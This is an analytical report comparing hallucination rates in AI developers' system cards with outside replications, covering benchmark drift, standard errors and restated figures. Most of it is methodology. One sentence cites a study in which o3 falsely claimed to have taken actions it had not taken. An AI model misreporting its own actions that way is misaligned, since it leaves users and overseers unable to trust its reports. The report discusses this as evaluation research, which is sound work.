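| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 20% |
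| April 2025 | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| April 2025 | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| August 2025 | o4-mini | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% | 50% |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% | 62% |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% | 77% |

In the January card, the third model's column heading, "GPT 4o-mini", is probably a mistake. The text above it names GPT-4o, and the February card gives GPT-4o the same two numbers after rounding.

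Whether the April models look worse than their predecessors depends partly on GPT-4o's rate. *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), a press article, cites the February card and gives GPT-4o a rate of 30%, but the card gives 52%, which is higher than both o3's 33% and o4-mini's 48%. So the new models hallucinated more than o1 on this test, but less than GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had been using. OpenAI's remark that smaller models tend to hallucinate more also depends on which models are compared. The small o3-mini has the lowest rate over all questions in the table, because it declined almost two-thirds of them.

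Two models appear in more than one card with different results. Between February and April, o1's right answers fell from 55% to 47% of all questions, and its wrong answers fell from 20% to 16%. Its error rate on the questions it attempted hardly changed, so most of the difference came from o1 abstaining more often.

The change for o4-mini is larger and stranger. Its hallucination rate was 48% in April and 36.1% in August, while its accuracy stayed at about 36%. The August card's section on hallucinations doesn't mention the difference.

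The numbers rule out little, but they make two explanations less likely. One is a change in the difficulty of the questions, which would probably have changed the accuracy as well. The other is that OpenAI updated o4-mini to be more cautious in general. In that case the model should also have abstained more on SimpleQA, but its implied abstentions there rose only from 1% to about 2%. The cause could be specific to PersonQA, such as a grader that began to count evasive replies as abstentions, or it could be a change in how o4-mini responds to questions about people. The cards contain no evidence that favors either of these.

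Whatever the reason, the 12-point restatement is large enough to change a conclusion. The August card introduced gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with a PersonQA hallucination rate of 49.1%. That is about the same as o4-mini's April result but 13 points worse than its August result. The restatement is also about two-thirds as large as the rise from o1 to o3 that made the news.

A third model, GPT-4.5, may have changed too. In May 2025, OpenAI opened its *Safety evaluations hub*, a web page of safety results that included PersonQA. eWeek reported that accuracy on that test ranged from 17% to 70% across the models on the hub. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* describes the hub as covering models such as "GPT-4.1 through 4.5". If those PersonQA results included GPT-4.5, its accuracy had fallen by at least 8 points from the 78% in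 its model card.

OpenAI seems to have stopped reporting PersonQA in its cards after the gpt-oss card. The GPT-5 card, published two days later, uses SimpleQA and long-form tests instead. The hallucination table in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, which covers a version from October 2025, contains only SimpleQA results. The PersonQA results therefore can't show whether GPT-5 improved on o3 at questions about people.

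### How much of a difference could be chance

Any test uses a limited number of questions, and a model may do better or worse on them than it would on others of the same kind. The standard error measures the typical size of this deviation. For a model that is wrong on a share p of n questions, it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

When two models are tested on separate, independent sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If the models are equally good, the difference will exceed two of these standard errors in about one comparison in twenty.

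In the GPT-5 card, gpt-5-thinking was wrong on 40% of SimpleQA questions and o3 on 46%. The test has 4,326 questions, so the standard error is about 0.75 points for each model's error rate and 1.06 points for the gap between them. The 6-point gap is more than five standard errors, far too large to be chance. On a 100-question test, the gap's standard error would be 7 points, and a 6-point gap would be almost no evidence of a real difference.

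This calculation is too cautious for most system cards, because developers normally give both models the same questions. A hard question tends to defeat both, and such questions don't affect the gap. Only the questions on which exactly one model is wrong count. If the new model alone is wrong on a share b of the questions and the old model alone on a share c, the gap is c − b and its standard error is

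√((b + c − (c − b)²) / n)

The next table applies this formula to the same 6-point gap. In the bottom row, the two models' errors are unrelated, and the result is the same as with the simpler method.

| Questions on which exactly one model is wrong | Standard error, 4,326 questions | Gap in standard errors | Standard error, 100 questions | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 points | 12.7 | 3.1 points | 1.9 |
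| 20% | 0.7 points | 8.9 | 4.4 points | 1.4 |
| 49% | 1.1 points | 5.6 | 7.0 points | 0.9 |

Two models from one developer probably share much of their training data and many of their errors, so the upper rows are more realistic. Readers could do this calculation if the developer published one more number, the share of questions that exactly one of the two models got wrong. The hallucination tables in OpenAI's cards don't include it.

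For PersonQA, we can instead calculate how many questions OpenAI would have needed for each difference to reach two standard errors. If we treat the results as independent, the gap between o1 and o3 would take only about 50 questions, and the change in o4-mini's restated figure about 140. With several hundred questions, chance would be an unlikely explanation for either difference.

OpenAI reports hallucination rates without confidence intervals in the o3-mini and GPT-4.5 cards, although it describes in the same cards how it calculates 95% intervals for its tests of dangerous capabilities. Its method resamples the model's repeated attempts at a fixed set of problems, and OpenAI warns that this can understate the uncertainty when the set is small. The warning also applies to hallucination tests, because repeated attempts at the same questions don't show how much a score would vary with new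 ones.

### When the test or the model changes

Judging a change by its standard error also requires that the two results differ only in the model tested. The grader, the questions, the settings or the older model itself may have changed between one card and the next. This is called drift, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

Several OpenAI model cards, from o3-mini's in January 2025 to GPT-5.5 Instant's in 2026, say that results for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the results at launch. The GPT-5.2 card adds that "evals are subject to some variation". OpenAI wrote on the hub that it regularly updates its evaluation methods, partly because old tests stop showing meaningful differences between models.

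The differences aren't always slight. The table shows OpenAI's results at two dates for the share of all SimpleQA questions that a model got wrong. The questions have been public since 2024, so a large private change to them is less likely than with PersonQA.

| Model | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% (SimpleQA paper, 2024) | 52% (GPT-5 card, August 2025) |
| o3 | 51% (April 2025) | 46% (GPT-5 card, August 2025) |
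| o4-mini | 79% (April 2025) | 75% (GPT-5 card, August 2025) |
| GPT-5 | 49% (version of 15 August) | 52% (version of 3 October) |

Gpt-5-thinking's rate of 40% is 11 points lower than the rate in o3's own card, but only 6 points lower than the o3 rate in the card where OpenAI compares the two models. Almost half of the 11-point improvement therefore comes from a change in o3's reported result.

Between April and August, the reported share of right answers rose and the share of wrong answers fell for both o3 and o4-mini, by about 4 or 5 points each. The similar changes suggest a common cause, such as a more lenient grader or a different prompt. But OpenAI could also have improved both models in that period, and its notes mention updates to models as well as to methods. The GPT-5 card's SimpleQA result for o4-mini is almost the same as the one in the gpt-oss card, published two days earlier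 in August.

The GPT-5 row is different because OpenAI named the two versions and tested them for the same document. The October version answered 44% of questions correctly and 52% incorrectly, compared with 46% and 49% for the August version. Even if we treat the samples as independent, the 3-point rise in wrong answers is nearly three standard errors, although rounding makes that figure uncertain. This update within one generation, under the same product name, changed the rate of wrong answers half as much as the step from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, and in the opposite direction.

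Graders and question sets can change just as much, as they did at Vectara and Artificial Analysis, but both evaluators announced the change. A change is more likely to mislead readers when the test keeps its name and they have no reason to suspect that anything is different.

System cards can change after publication. Willison quotes a version of the April card in which the hallucination table contained only PersonQA. The card now also includes SimpleQA and a sentence describing the effect there as minor, but its title page still has the original date of 16 April. The GPT-6 Astra card is better in this respect because it opens with a change log in which OpenAI dated its revisions of 9 September 2026 and described them.

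### Separating a real change from drift

The safest comparison is between two models that a developer tested together. If OpenAI runs o1 and o3 on the same questions with the same grader, making the grader stricter will usually raise both hallucination rates but should not change which model's rate is higher. o3's higher rate on PersonQA is probably a real difference in behavior, because OpenAI reported both models in one card, the gap is large, and o3 also has the higher rate on SimpleQA.

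When a developer tests both models together, the older one may have changed since launch. If OpenAI has improved o3 since April, the August comparison with gpt-5-thinking understates the gain over the original. An update that made an older model worse would instead exaggerate the new generation's improvement. A developer can avoid this by keeping the launch version and testing it alongside the current one.

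Combining results from two cards is riskier, even when a model appears in both. GPT-4.5's PersonQA rate in the February card is 19%, and o3's in the April card is 33%, a gap of 14 points. But o1 is in both cards, and its rate fell by 4 points between them. Compared with o1 in the same card, GPT-4.5 was 1 point better and o3 was 17 points worse, which makes the gap 18 points. This adjusted figure is correct only if whatever changed o1's result would have changed GPT-4.5's by the same amount. If o1's rate fell only because OpenAI had updated the model, no adjustment would be needed, and 14 points would be the better estimate.

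OpenAI could detect changes in its test by including a model with fixed parameters in every new card. It can update o1 or o4-mini at any time, but the published parameters of gpt-oss-120b are fixed. If OpenAI ran that model with the same software and settings each time, any change in its score beyond chance would come from the test. A drop in its hallucination rate from 49% to 40%, for example, would mean that the questions or the grading had become easier. This check would not catch every kind of drift, since a new grader might treat the model's answers differently from those of newer models, but it would have helped to explain the restatement of o4-mini's score.

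A developer can also compare two models on live traffic with an A/B test, randomly assigning users to the old or new model during the same period so that both face the same mix of topics and current events. OpenAI did this for sycophancy when it launched GPT-5. On a fixed set of prompts, gpt-5-main's sycophancy score was 64% lower than GPT-4o's, and in early A/B tests the prevalence of sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users. The two methods measure slightly different things, but their agreement makes the improvement more credible than either result would alone. The GPT-5 card has no A/B result for hallucinations.

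### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's closest thing to a continuous series of hallucination measurements is its test on prompts like those ChatGPT users write. According to Aigazine, an AI news site, the GPT-5.2 card compares three successive reasoning models on thousands of these prompts, and a language model with web access grades the answers.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
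|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The newest model has 47% fewer incorrect claims and 34% fewer responses with a major error than GPT-5.1, but only 27% and 21% fewer than GPT-5. Aigazine presents this as a drop in hallucinations of roughly 30 to 40%. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so part of the newest model's improvement over GPT-5.1 only made up for that decline. A model card that compared only the latest two models would not have shown this.

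The rates are now so low that rounding matters. GPT-5's reported rate of incorrect claims, 1.1%, could be anything from 1.05% to 1.15%, and GPT-5.2's, 0.8%, anything from 0.75% to 0.85%. The reduction could therefore be anywhere from 19% to 35%, even before considering chance.

How much of these gaps chance could explain depends on the exact number of prompts. If OpenAI collected 2,000 responses from each model, and we treat the samples as independent, the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in responses with a major error is 3.7 standard errors. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 is only 1.9 standard errors, and the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is 1.7. With 5,000 responses from each model, GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-5 would be 3 standard errors. GPT-5.2's improvement over GPT-5.1 is therefore fairly secure, but settling the comparison with GPT-5 would require a larger sample or the question-by-question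 results.

Claim-level rates come from a much larger sample, but errors tend to cluster within responses, so the claims are usually not independent. If 2,000 responses contained 30 claims each and all 60,000 claims were independent, the gap of 0.3 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 would be more than 5 standard errors wide. When errors within a response have a correlation of r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r), where m is the number of claims per response. With 30 claims and a modest correlation of 0.1, the standard error nearly doubles, and the same gap shrinks to 2.7 standard errors. An evaluator who counts claims as independent will therefore overstate the certainty of a claim-level result, and will overstate it more when responses are longer.

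This series can be combined with the result in the GPT-5 card only if OpenAI tested GPT-5 with the same kinds of prompts, the same grader and the same version of the model for both cards. OpenAI's own notes on model versions make the last condition doubtful. If all three conditions hold, GPT-5.2's claim-level rate is about 75% below o3's, because gpt-5-thinking's rate was 65% lower than o3's in the GPT-5 card and GPT-5.2's was a further 27% lower. A test that included both o3 and GPT-5.2 would measure the difference directly.

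## Which developer results outside evaluators have reproduced

Outside evaluators have confirmed the direction of several changes that developers report, but rarely their size. Independent tests support OpenAI's claims that GPT-5.2 makes fewer errors than GPT-5 and that Astra makes fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of OpenAI's best-known results, the doubling of the PersonQA hallucination rate from o1 to o3 and a 52.5% reduction for GPT-5.5 Instant, still come only from the company's own tests.

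This section compares results in system cards with those from outside tests, mainly Artificial Analysis's closed-book test, HalluHard and a very small test of biographies. The search for outside results did not cover reruns of PersonQA or of OpenAI's long-form tests, SimpleQA runs by Kaggle, Epoch AI or university groups, or the hallucination results in Google's and xAI's own cards. The table at the end marks these as "not searched", because outside results may exist. "None found" means that a limited search found no outside test.

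### PersonQA and questions about people

Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun PersonQA unless the company shares its questions, but outsiders can ask models about other people and see whether the models rank similarly. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, did this with one person, himself. He sent models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false facts in each answer.

This design removes one common source of error because the grader knows the facts of his own life. Monperrus could tell that Grok 4 had named the wrong doctoral supervisor and that several models had credited him with a European research grant he never won, claims that a web search might not have settled.

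Five OpenAI models appear in both tests. The PersonQA column gives wrong answers as a share of all questions.

| Model | PersonQA | False facts in Monperrus's biography |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 14.8% | 0 |
| o1-mini | 27.4% | 4 |
| o4-mini | 48% in April 2025, 36.1% in August | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 53.2% | 10 or more |

The five models form ten pairs, and the two tests rank eight of those pairs in the same order. Two unrelated rankings would agree at least that well about 12% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that PersonQA's ranking holds for other people.

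The biography test also counts errors without dividing by the number of claims, which penalizes long answers. The longest answer came from gpt-oss-20b, the model with the most errors, and was eight times as long as the shortest. A model can avoid errors by saying little. One Qwen model replied that no widely recognized figure had that name, which Monperrus accepts as correct but considers a different kind of failure.

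The test includes neither o1 nor o3, so it can't confirm that o3 hallucinates about twice as often as o1. A 2025 study of o3 by the research group Transluce can't confirm this either, because it examined actions the model falsely claimed to have taken, not facts about people. Like PersonQA, the test does show that o4-mini makes more errors about people than o1-mini and o3-mini, the small reasoning models that came before it.

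### SimpleQA

SimpleQA should be the easiest of OpenAI's tests to rerun, because the questions and the grader's instructions are public. The closest thing to a rerun comes from Google, a competitor, where Haas and colleagues ran OpenAI's models on the original questions when they built SimpleQA Verified. GPT-5 scored 12.1 points higher than GPT-4o on their F1 measure.

OpenAI's own figures are consistent with that lead, provided that Google also tested the version of GPT-5 with reasoning. In the GPT-5 card, that version, gpt-5-thinking, got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong, for an F1 of 56. GPT-4o got 52% wrong, so it got at most 48% right and its F1 was at most 48. GPT-5's lead in OpenAI's test was therefore at least 8 points.

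This is one of the more convincing confirmations because Google had no reason to favor OpenAI. It may not be an exact rerun, since Google may have used a different grader and later versions of the models. It also confirms only the lead over GPT-4o, not the much smaller lead over o3 that OpenAI reported in the same card.

Google ran SimpleQA Verified on its own Gemini models, so someone outside Google would have to repeat the test to reproduce those scores independently. Anyone can do so, because the 1,000 questions are public.

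### GPT-5's fivefold reduction in long answers

OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 card that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer factual errors than o3 on prompts from LongFact and FActScore. The prompts are public and OpenAI published its grading instructions, so outsiders could try to rerun the test. Fan and colleagues give a rate of about 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, but they quote that figure from OpenAI, so it is not an independent rerun.

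OpenAI's charts suggest that much of the improvement reflects how badly o3 did. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* covers seven models. On LongFact's questions about concepts, five of them had rates between 0.8% and 1.1%, and the other two had 2.3% and 5.9%. If the fivefold reduction holds on these questions, o3 must be the model at 5.9%, because no other rate is five times as high as another. The chart also includes GPT-4o and o4-mini, and only one of them can have had 2.3%, so at least one of these two earlier models was already at 1.1% or below, about the same as gpt-5-thinking.

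An outsider who compared GPT-5 with that model would find almost no improvement on these questions, but OpenAI's result would still be correct. To replicate the fivefold claim, an evaluator has to include o3.

By the same reasoning, the charts imply that gpt-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 3.7% on FActScore's biographies without browsing. With browsing, its rate on the same prompts works out at 1.0%, based on OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. An outside test without browsing could therefore find nearly four times as many errors as OpenAI's test with it, even if both were accurate.

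The biography test is weak evidence that the small models improved. Monperrus found seven false facts in o4-mini's answer and none in the answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. He also found none in the answer from the older o3-mini, so a model released before GPT-5 could also write a biography without false facts.

Outside evidence that GPT-5 is more faithful to a source text is weaker, because it barely beat GPT-4o on Vectara's summarization leaderboard. Large gains in factual accuracy may not bring equally large gains in summarization.

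### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2

Of the developers' claims, the one that GPT-5.2 Thinking makes fewer errors than GPT-5 Thinking has the strongest outside support. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%*, citing OpenAI's card, reports that the share of incorrect claims fell from 1.1% to 0.8%, or by 27%, on prompts like those ChatGPT users write. On HalluHard, an outside benchmark, the average hallucination rate without search fell from 64.8% to 53.8%, or by 17%.

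The hallucination rate on HalluHard fell in every subject, by 13.4 points in law, 12.0 in research, 9.8 in medicine and 9.0 in programming. The rate also fell between the two models when both answered without reasoning.

Chance probably doesn't explain the gaps. Claims within one conversation are not independent, but even if each conversation counted as a single observation, the gaps would be 2.7 to 3.5 standard errors wide in the three subjects with citations and 1.9 standard errors wide in programming.

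The accuracy of the judge is a bigger concern. Fan and colleagues checked it by having two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The judge's labels matched the students' for 97.0% of claims on whether the cited source existed and was described correctly, but for only 87.9% on whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other about support for 92.5% of claims.

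Disagreement on one claim in eight makes the absolute rates uncertain. The comparison between generations is less affected if the judge was equally accurate for both, but ten answers in one subject are too few to show that it was. The judge ran on GPT-5-mini, which is less of a concern here than it would be in a comparison with Claude.

Monperrus found no false facts in the biography GPT-5 wrote, two in GPT-5.1's and none in GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.1 was also the worst of the three in OpenAI's own results, but two mistakes in one biography are very little evidence.

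GPT-5.2 does better on both of the main tests, but the two tests give very different hallucination rates. A user who asks everyday questions in ChatGPT will probably see a rate closer to OpenAI's, while one who asks for citations to obscure papers without search will probably see a rate closer to HalluHard's.

### GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Instant

OpenAI released two models under the GPT-5.5 name in spring 2026. One is a reasoning model, which the company calls GPT-5.5 Thinking when it needs to distinguish the two. The other, GPT-5.5 Instant, runs with little reasoning and became the default in ChatGPT. Each has its own model card and predecessor, so a test of one can't confirm a claim about the other.

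#### Thinking

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5, a reasoning model, with GPT-5.4 on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged an error. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

Taken literally, the 23% implies that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because a higher share multiplied by 1.23 would exceed 100%. OpenAI may instead mean that the share of claims that were wrong fell by 23%. In that case, its explanation works if the new model made about 26% more claims per response, because the average number of errors per response would then fall by only 3%.

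Very difficult prompts could have the same effect. If 10% of claims are wrong and each response contains 30 independent claims, 96% of responses will contain at least one error. Cutting the claim-level rate by 23% lowers that share only to 91%. Either way, someone who needs an entire answer without errors gained little from the new model on these prompts.

However, in another test in the card, which used prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI found more cases of fabricated facts with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4. The company suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other, and planned to investigate.

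The outside result barely agrees with the more favorable test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's net score on AA-Omniscience was 14 points higher than GPT-5.4's. Most of the increase came from greater knowledge, with a "modest improvement" in hallucination. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 still had a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

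OpenAI gave Artificial Analysis access to the model before its release, which might raise doubts about the evaluator's independence. But Artificial Analysis used its own questions and published a rate that reflected badly on OpenAI.

#### Instant

According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a catalog of public claims and their sources, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts. It also reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on user-flagged conversations.

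OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets of prompts:

- **Factuality-heavy:** conversations typical of ChatGPT use in which facts matter a lot.
- **User-flagged:** conversations in which users reported a factual error by an earlier model.
- **High-stakes:** difficult medical, legal and financial prompts.

For all three sets, a language model with web access looks for factual errors, and OpenAI calculates both a claim-level and a response-level rate. As in the Astra card, OpenAI warns that the rates don't represent normal use.

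The card says the improvements are significant on all three sets but names no statistical test. For its results on disallowed content, OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which counts only the prompts on which exactly one of two models fails. The same test would have suited the response-level hallucination rates.

No outside test of the 52.5% reduction turned up. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 86%, but that was for the Thinking model at the highest reasoning setting, so it doesn't contradict the reduction. HalluHard's legal and medical questions would be a good starting point for a conceptual replication. An evaluator would need to run GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant on them with the same search setting and report both the claim-level and the response-level rate. The Thinking model's results show how much those two rates can differ.

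### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations in which users had flagged an error, measuring whether each response contained any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI found that Astra did better than Sol on both measures, especially at very low reasoning settings.

The second measure is useful because a user has already identified a mistake, so the grader can check for it. But it covers only old mistakes, and a model could stop making them while introducing new ones, which the first measure can detect.

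Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also reports an improvement, on AA-Omniscience. At maximum reasoning effort, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. This is a conceptual replication, with different questions and a different grader. It is more persuasive because OpenAI's remarks suggest the improvement should be smaller at maximum reasoning effort.

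Both percentages leave out the questions a model answered correctly. If Sol got 56% of all questions right and Astra 60%, Sol would be wrong on about 40% of all questions (92% of the remaining 44%) and Astra on about 20% (51% of the remaining 40%). The reduction is also about half at other plausible accuracies.

In this example, wrong answers fall by 20 points, but right answers rise by only 4. Abstentions and partly correct answers account for the other 16. Astra therefore probably improved on this test mainly by holding back more often rather than by having more knowledge. OpenAI's user-flagged conversations don't show which of the two changed, because a model can avoid an error either by getting the fact right or by leaving it out.

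Artificial Analysis (2025) released 600 questions, which developers could use to train a model to abstain on similar ones. If OpenAI had trained Astra on the answers, accuracy would probably have risen by more than 4 points. The observed pattern could have come from training Astra to abstain on similar questions or from a general improvement in its judgment. The result agrees with OpenAI's test on real conversations, which makes a general improvement more likely.

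### How a model can improve on one test but not another

On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 has a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5 (86% versus 81%), although it gave wrong answers to fewer of all the questions (37% versus 49%). The hallucination rate excludes questions answered correctly. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers instead of declining on a larger share of the rest.

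The next table extends this comparison to other models. Any two of the net score, accuracy and hallucination rate determine the third, and an asterisk marks figures calculated this way. These figures could be off by a point or two, or by about four points for hallucination rates. Entries use each model's highest listed setting, except those for GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 4 Carbon, which use the setting in the published result.

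| Model | Test version | Net score | Right | Wrong over all | Hallucination rate (wrong over not right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | −10* | 39% | 49%* | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Original | 33 | 55%* | 22%* | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Original | 26 | 46%* | 20%* | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 20 | 57% | 37%* | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 43 | 67% | 24%* | 73%* |
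| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 46 | 68% | 22%* | 69%* |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 54 | 59%* | 5%* | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has roughly twice the hallucination rate of Opus 4.7 on the original test. But as a share of all questions, its wrong answers are only about four percentage points higher, while its right answers are about 21 points higher. Many users would prefer it despite its much higher hallucination rate.

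Error rates also depend on the kind of question. Users in ChatGPT conversations often ask about something the model knows or can look up, so more knowledge or better use of search will lower the error rate. AA-Omniscience tests recall of specialized facts from memory, so a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will do badly there however well it searches. HalluHard also requires the model to cite a source.

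More reasoning doesn't reduce every kind of error. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) describes a test with nonsense questions, on which the extra reasoning in reasoning models often rationalized the nonsense instead of objecting to it. A developer's report of fewer false claims on ordinary questions and an outsider's finding of no improvement on questions with a false premise could therefore both be correct.

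For these reasons, Artificial Analysis's result for GPT-5.5 doesn't refute OpenAI's. To refute it, an outsider would have to test the same pair of models on similar prompts, at similar settings, and find the opposite change.

### Claude, Gemini and Grok

Outside evaluators have tested many models from Anthropic, Google and xAI. Their results are harder to match to the developers' own claims, because developers and evaluators often test different models or report different measures.

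#### Anthropic

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes separate tests for factual hallucinations and "input hallucinations". It reports that the model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the summary adds no independent evidence.

Anthropic's later claim that Mythos 5.1 gives both more right and more wrong answers than Mythos 5 is easier to check in principle. Artificial Analysis's figures show the same pattern in two other Claude models. Fable 5.1 gave more fully right answers and more wrong answers than Opus 4.7, and the combined share of questions with either kind of answer rose from about 65% to 91%. That makes Anthropic's claim plausible, but it doesn't test the change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1.

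Second-hand figures for Claude need particular care. A comment on Hacker News, a technology forum, gives Fable 5 a hallucination rate of 48% on AA-Omniscience. The results page from Jackson and colleagues gives the model 65% accuracy at maximum effort. Those two figures would give a net score of 48, but the best score on that page was 44, so the 48% hallucination rate must come from another setting or edition of the results, or be wrong.

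A developer can also run the public AA-Omniscience questions itself and publish the score in a model card. Readers could easily compare that score with Artificial Analysis's result for the same model, as long as the test version and settings matched.

#### Google

Artificial Analysis found hallucination rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon on the current version of the test, among the lowest of any model. These results would support a claim by Google that its newest models rarely guess, but they don't reproduce any particular result from its model cards.

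Carbon did better than Argon overall on this test, and Argon's hallucination rate was lower partly because it answered fewer questions. Carbon has the highest net score, 54, while Argon isn't among the top three, so it scored no higher than 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that means Argon answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, compared with about 59% for Carbon.

A very weak model can have a low hallucination rate. The lowest rate on the earlier results page, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, far too few to store many specialized facts.

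#### xAI

Outside results for xAI's Grok models are mixed. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4 third by net score. That month, Monperrus counted nine false facts in the biography Grok 4 wrote of him, more than in any other model's except gpt-oss-20b's. By the time GPT-5.5 came out, the newer Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate of any model Artificial Analysis listed.

The question format could explain part of the difference. Each AA-Omniscience question covers one fact, which makes abstaining easy, while a request for a biography encourages a model to keep adding details. Nine errors in one answer could also be bad luck. Outside evaluators can disagree with one another as well as with developers, so an xAI claim could look confirmed or doubtful depending on which evaluator a reader consults.

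### The replication record

None of these outside results reverses the direction of a change that a developer reported for the same pair of models.

| Developer's claim | Outside evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: o3 hallucinates about twice as often as o1 on PersonQA | Monperrus tested neither model. Outside reruns: not searched | Untested |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 does better than GPT-4o on SimpleQA | Haas and colleagues found a 12.1-point lead on the same questions, possibly with a different grader | Close to a rerun; direction confirmed and size compatible |
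| OpenAI: gpt-5-thinking makes over five times fewer errors than o3 on LongFact and FActScore prompts | Outside reruns: not searched | Untested |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.2 Thinking makes fewer incorrect claims than GPT-5 Thinking | Fan and colleagues found lower rates in all four subjects | Conceptually replicated |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 Thinking makes fewer errors than GPT-5.4 on user-flagged conversations | Artificial Analysis found a modest improvement in hallucination | Conceptually replicated, weakly |
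| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 Instant makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts | None found | Untested |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra makes fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on user-flagged conversations | Artificial Analysis found a rate of 51%, down from 92% | Conceptually replicated |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.1 gives more right and more wrong answers than Mythos 5 | A similar pattern between two other Claude models. Direct tests: not searched | Untested |
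| Google: hallucination rates in Gemini cards | Artificial Analysis found 4% for Argon and 11% for Carbon. Google's own figures: not searched | Not compared |
| xAI: hallucination rates in Grok cards | Mixed results from Artificial Analysis and Monperrus. xAI's own figures: not searched | Not compared |

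## How much weight one developer-run result can bear

Several developer claims in the table above lack an outside test, which is common in AI evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results cover 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, and for 98.2% of those pairs only one party had reported a score.

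That party is often an outside evaluator, so the figure doesn't mean developers ran 98.2% of the tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, 95.5% of the 401 models had scores only from outsiders, and 1.5% had scores only from their own developer. Developer-only reporting was most common on benchmarks for AI agents (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%).

Outside results are also scarce in the reports that developers publish with their models. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, drawn at random from 64. Only eight included any third-party evaluation. Twenty-two took some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, which may have used a different grader or prompt. Language models classified the reports' contents, and no person had checked the results. The sample leaves out closed models such as GPT-5,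 and the counts would miss any tests that outsiders may have run later. They still give a fair picture of the evidence a reader has when an open-weight model is released.

### When several parties report a score

When more than one organization reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark, the scores often differed. Reuel and colleagues examined 181 groups of such scores. In 94 of them (51.9%), the highest and lowest scores were more than 5% of the metric's range apart, which is more than five points for a percentage.

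They also give a much lower figure, 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairings that several parties had reported. Most of those pairings probably have no metric that two organizations both measured, so the 51.9% is the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, though it comes from only 181 cases.

The threshold works poorly for hallucination rates. If a developer reports 1% and an outsider finds 5%, the outsider's error rate is five times as high, but the gap is only four points, so it isn't flagged. On a small test, chance alone can produce a gap large enough to be flagged. If a model had an even chance of getting each of 100 questions right, two runs would differ by more than five points about 44% of the time. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold ignores this kind of variation.

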